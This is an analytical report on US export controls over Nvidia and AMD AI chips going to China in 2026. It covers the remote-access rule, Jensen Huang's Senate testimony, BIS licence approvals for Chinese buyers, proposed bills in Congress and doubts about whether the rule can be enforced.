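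### Chinese companies and the H200 conditions

Teter said in his interview that around early 2026, Kessler sent him draft national security conditions for selling the H200 to China. Teter showed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, and combined their edits into a single position. At Kessler's request, he then presented that position on a call with officials from several US agencies.

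Regulators often consult industry, and conditions that no buyer can meet are of little use. But these conditions were supposed to protect the United States from some of the companies editing them, and the go-between was a seller that wanted the deals to go through.

Teter's account is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's denial, a few weeks earlier, that its customers ask it to lobby the US government for different rules on chips for China. Its spokesman John Rizzo made the denial, according to TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026). Nvidia was passing its Chinese customers' views on export controls to the US government, though Rizzo could argue that suggesting edits to licence conditions is different from lobbying for a new policy.

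### The Senate hearing

On 3 December Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and that this "cannot be tolerated" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The remote access rule had taken effect two weeks earlier, but Scott may still have been right about the remote use, because existing operators have until February to obtain a licence. He also demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter.

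Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were "not about who Mr. Huang slept with" but about how he had profited by endangering national security and why the government had let him. She accused him of repeatedly lying to the public and investors. Other senators also accused him of lying about chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* (2026).

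In his written statement, Huang denied knowingly helping smugglers. He said he believed that Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a customer that "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. This denial covers only what Nvidia believed about its customers, not what they did. He said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, but acknowledged that recent reports had raised more questions.

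He also said the government had never given him a "defensive" briefing about Alice Huang, which warns someone that a foreign agency may be targeting them. If that is true, US officials did not warn him in the year after they told the president about the relationship in October 2025.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agreed to testify before the same committee on 10 December, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026). He is better placed than Huang to explain why the Commerce Department took so long to act against Megaspeed.

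### Bessent's view and the sales to China

On 20 November, after returning from Asia with President Trump, Bessent argued on CNBC that the government did not need to further restrict sales of older Nvidia chips to China, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). He said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that remote access "has been curtailed".

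According to BIS, Bessent's department had helped write the rule he was defending. Three days later, BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. For months, Bessent had wanted Megaspeed listed, so he presumably meant that the general rules were adequate, not that officials had finished applying them.

The day before the interview, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had published figures on the chips that BIS was allowing Chinese companies to buy. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips under 21 licence applications. They were Nvidia H200s and roughly comparable MI325Xs from its competitor AMD. The two companies had asked to sell more than 3.4 million, so BIS approved about a quarter.

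| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

The Defense Department has identified all four companies as having ties to the Chinese military. Together they account for about 31% of the approved chips.

The approvals make the remote access rule look rather inconsistent. A supplier now needs a licence to equip a data centre that rents about 760 H200s to Alibaba, while BIS has allowed Alibaba to buy nearly 100 times as many chips. But BIS requires a licence in both cases, so it can examine the buyer and attach conditions, which it could not do when Alibaba rented chips from Megaspeed. The H200 is also a generation older than the Blackwells that Megaspeed was buying.

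BIS replied that its January rule had imposed "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. Teter's testimony that Chinese buyers helped edit the conditions weakens that defence.

The 879,868 chips were approved for sale, but Chinese companies may not have received them all. Nvidia described its H200 shipments as "limited", and said in the week of 16 November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, even though it still had licences to do so.

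The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, published before the November rule, criticizes the H200 policy as ambiguous and difficult to enforce, and argues that the sales would help China develop better AI models. Bessent's claim that the proper restrictions are in place is more convincing for renting, where the government had just acted, than for direct sales.

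### The bills in Congress

In their second letter to Huang's side, the three House chairmen also told Congress what they wanted it to do. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026) includes their call to pass four bills as part of the annual defence policy act, which Congress reliably passes every year:

- The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access directly.
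- The Chip Security Act, as introduced, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China.
- The MATCH Act is mainly about equipment for making chips, and would press allied countries to adopt controls like the American ones.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, including Tom Cotton, who asked in 2025 for an investigation of Megaspeed, as CM Trade Law reports.

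The November rule makes this bill less urgent but does not replace it. The rule does not seem to cover data centres in the United States, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology says the bill is meant to clarify that BIS can control some foreign use of computing power hosted there. A statute would also give BIS firmer legal authority over existing rentals.

The other three bills deal with problems that the rule mostly does not address. Location checks would help against smuggling, and the power to block sales would let Congress stop sales like those approved for Alibaba and Tencent. Bessent's position implies that at least the blocking power is unnecessary.

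The chairmen had little time because the current Congress ends in early January. Bills that have not become law by then lapse, as the first Remote Access Security Act did two years earlier. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Mast, Moolenaar and Crawford will lose their chairmanships. Scrutiny may not decrease, however, because Warren is in line to lead the Banking Committee and promised to fight for "aggressive action" on AI in the new Congress.

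### How Nvidia responded

In its recent public statements, Nvidia has emphasised its own compliance and has not attacked the rule. Huang told the Senate that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's responsibility was to comply fully. He said the company had created the post of vice president of global intelligence, in addition to the chief compliance officer it had already announced. Its chief security officer will now report directly to him.

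He also pointed to Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's technology for helping to detect and prevent smuggling. He said no company could stop smuggling alone and asked the government to work with Nvidia. This is reasonable, since the chips change hands several times before anyone uses them, but it also puts some of the blame on others.

Nvidia does not seem to have expected the rule to hurt its business much. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia’s Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move*, links to a report that the company raised its revenue forecast for the following year in the week the rule came out. A forecast for the whole company can't show how many sales it expected to lose in Southeast Asia. But if customers elsewhere want more chips than Nvidia can supply, it can sell them the ones that would have gone to Malaysia.

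Data centre operators have more to lose, because they can't easily move their buildings or replace a large Chinese tenant. Morrison Foerster advises them to review their contracts and customer checks, and to consider raising concerns with BIS directly or through trade associations before comments close on 19 January 2027.

### Whether the rule will work

BIS now has much more licensing work. Suppliers need licences for most advanced chips going to five countries, and data centres with large Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain theirs. Nvidia said the review and licensing of its H200 sales took more than half a year. If other applications take as long, an operator that applied on the first day would miss the February deadline by about three months.

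The H200 was probably unusually slow because BIS was letting powerful chips into China under a new policy. An application to supply a Malaysian bank should be much simpler, and many shipments won't need an application because of the exemption for American companies. BIS could also hold off punishing operators whose applications are pending, but then large rentals to Chinese companies would continue without a licence after the deadline.

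A harder problem is finding out who is really using the chips. The Institute for Security and Technology called remote access the "path of least resistance" for companies trying to get round the controls on shipments, and said controlling it would require providers to verify their customers much as banks do. The November rule requires such checks, but relies on suppliers and data centres to carry them out.

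Teter's interview gives some reason to doubt how strict those companies are. He indicated that in 2025 he might not have taken up to 50 missing Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. A few chips can go missing from an inventory for innocent reasons, and 50 Blackwells have only about 15% of the computing power that triggers the control on renting. But a smuggler could repeat a small theft at many sites.

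He also confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, as facilitators for H200 sales. The committee describes both as reported front companies. When asked about reports that they might be fronts for smuggling, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. Preventing it matters if BIS approves a sale because it trusts the buyer and the chips then go to a military laboratory.

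The rule makes it riskier for suppliers to be careless, and the scandal has given Nvidia strong reasons to be more careful. Technology such as Fleet Intelligence may help find missing chips, but knowing that a chip is in Malaysia does not reveal who is renting it.

The rule's effect will depend partly on whether BIS changes the 12 million TPP threshold after the comment period. Operators will probably ask for a higher one. That would let BIS concentrate on the largest rentals, but would also make it easier for a Chinese company to stay under the threshold by splitting its work between several providers.

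The rule could also push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips. Huang repeated to the Senate his argument that the United States benefits when the world builds AI on American technology. A Chinese company that loses access to Nvidia chips in Malaysia may switch to Huawei's and start writing its software for them.

Nvidia's own spokesman, Rizzo, gave evidence against this argument when he said that Beijing had "consistently promoted its own domestic alternatives", including Huawei's, and had strictly limited imports of Nvidia's data centre products. If China is trying to replace American chips anyway, renting them to its companies may only delay the change, and those companies can train powerful models in the meantime.

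Renting might still have done more than direct sales to keep Chinese companies on Nvidia's technology, because China's import limits do not apply to chips in Malaysia. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in the same month that the United States restricted renting, so Chinese companies lost easy access to both legal sources. They now have more reason to buy from Huawei or from smugglers.
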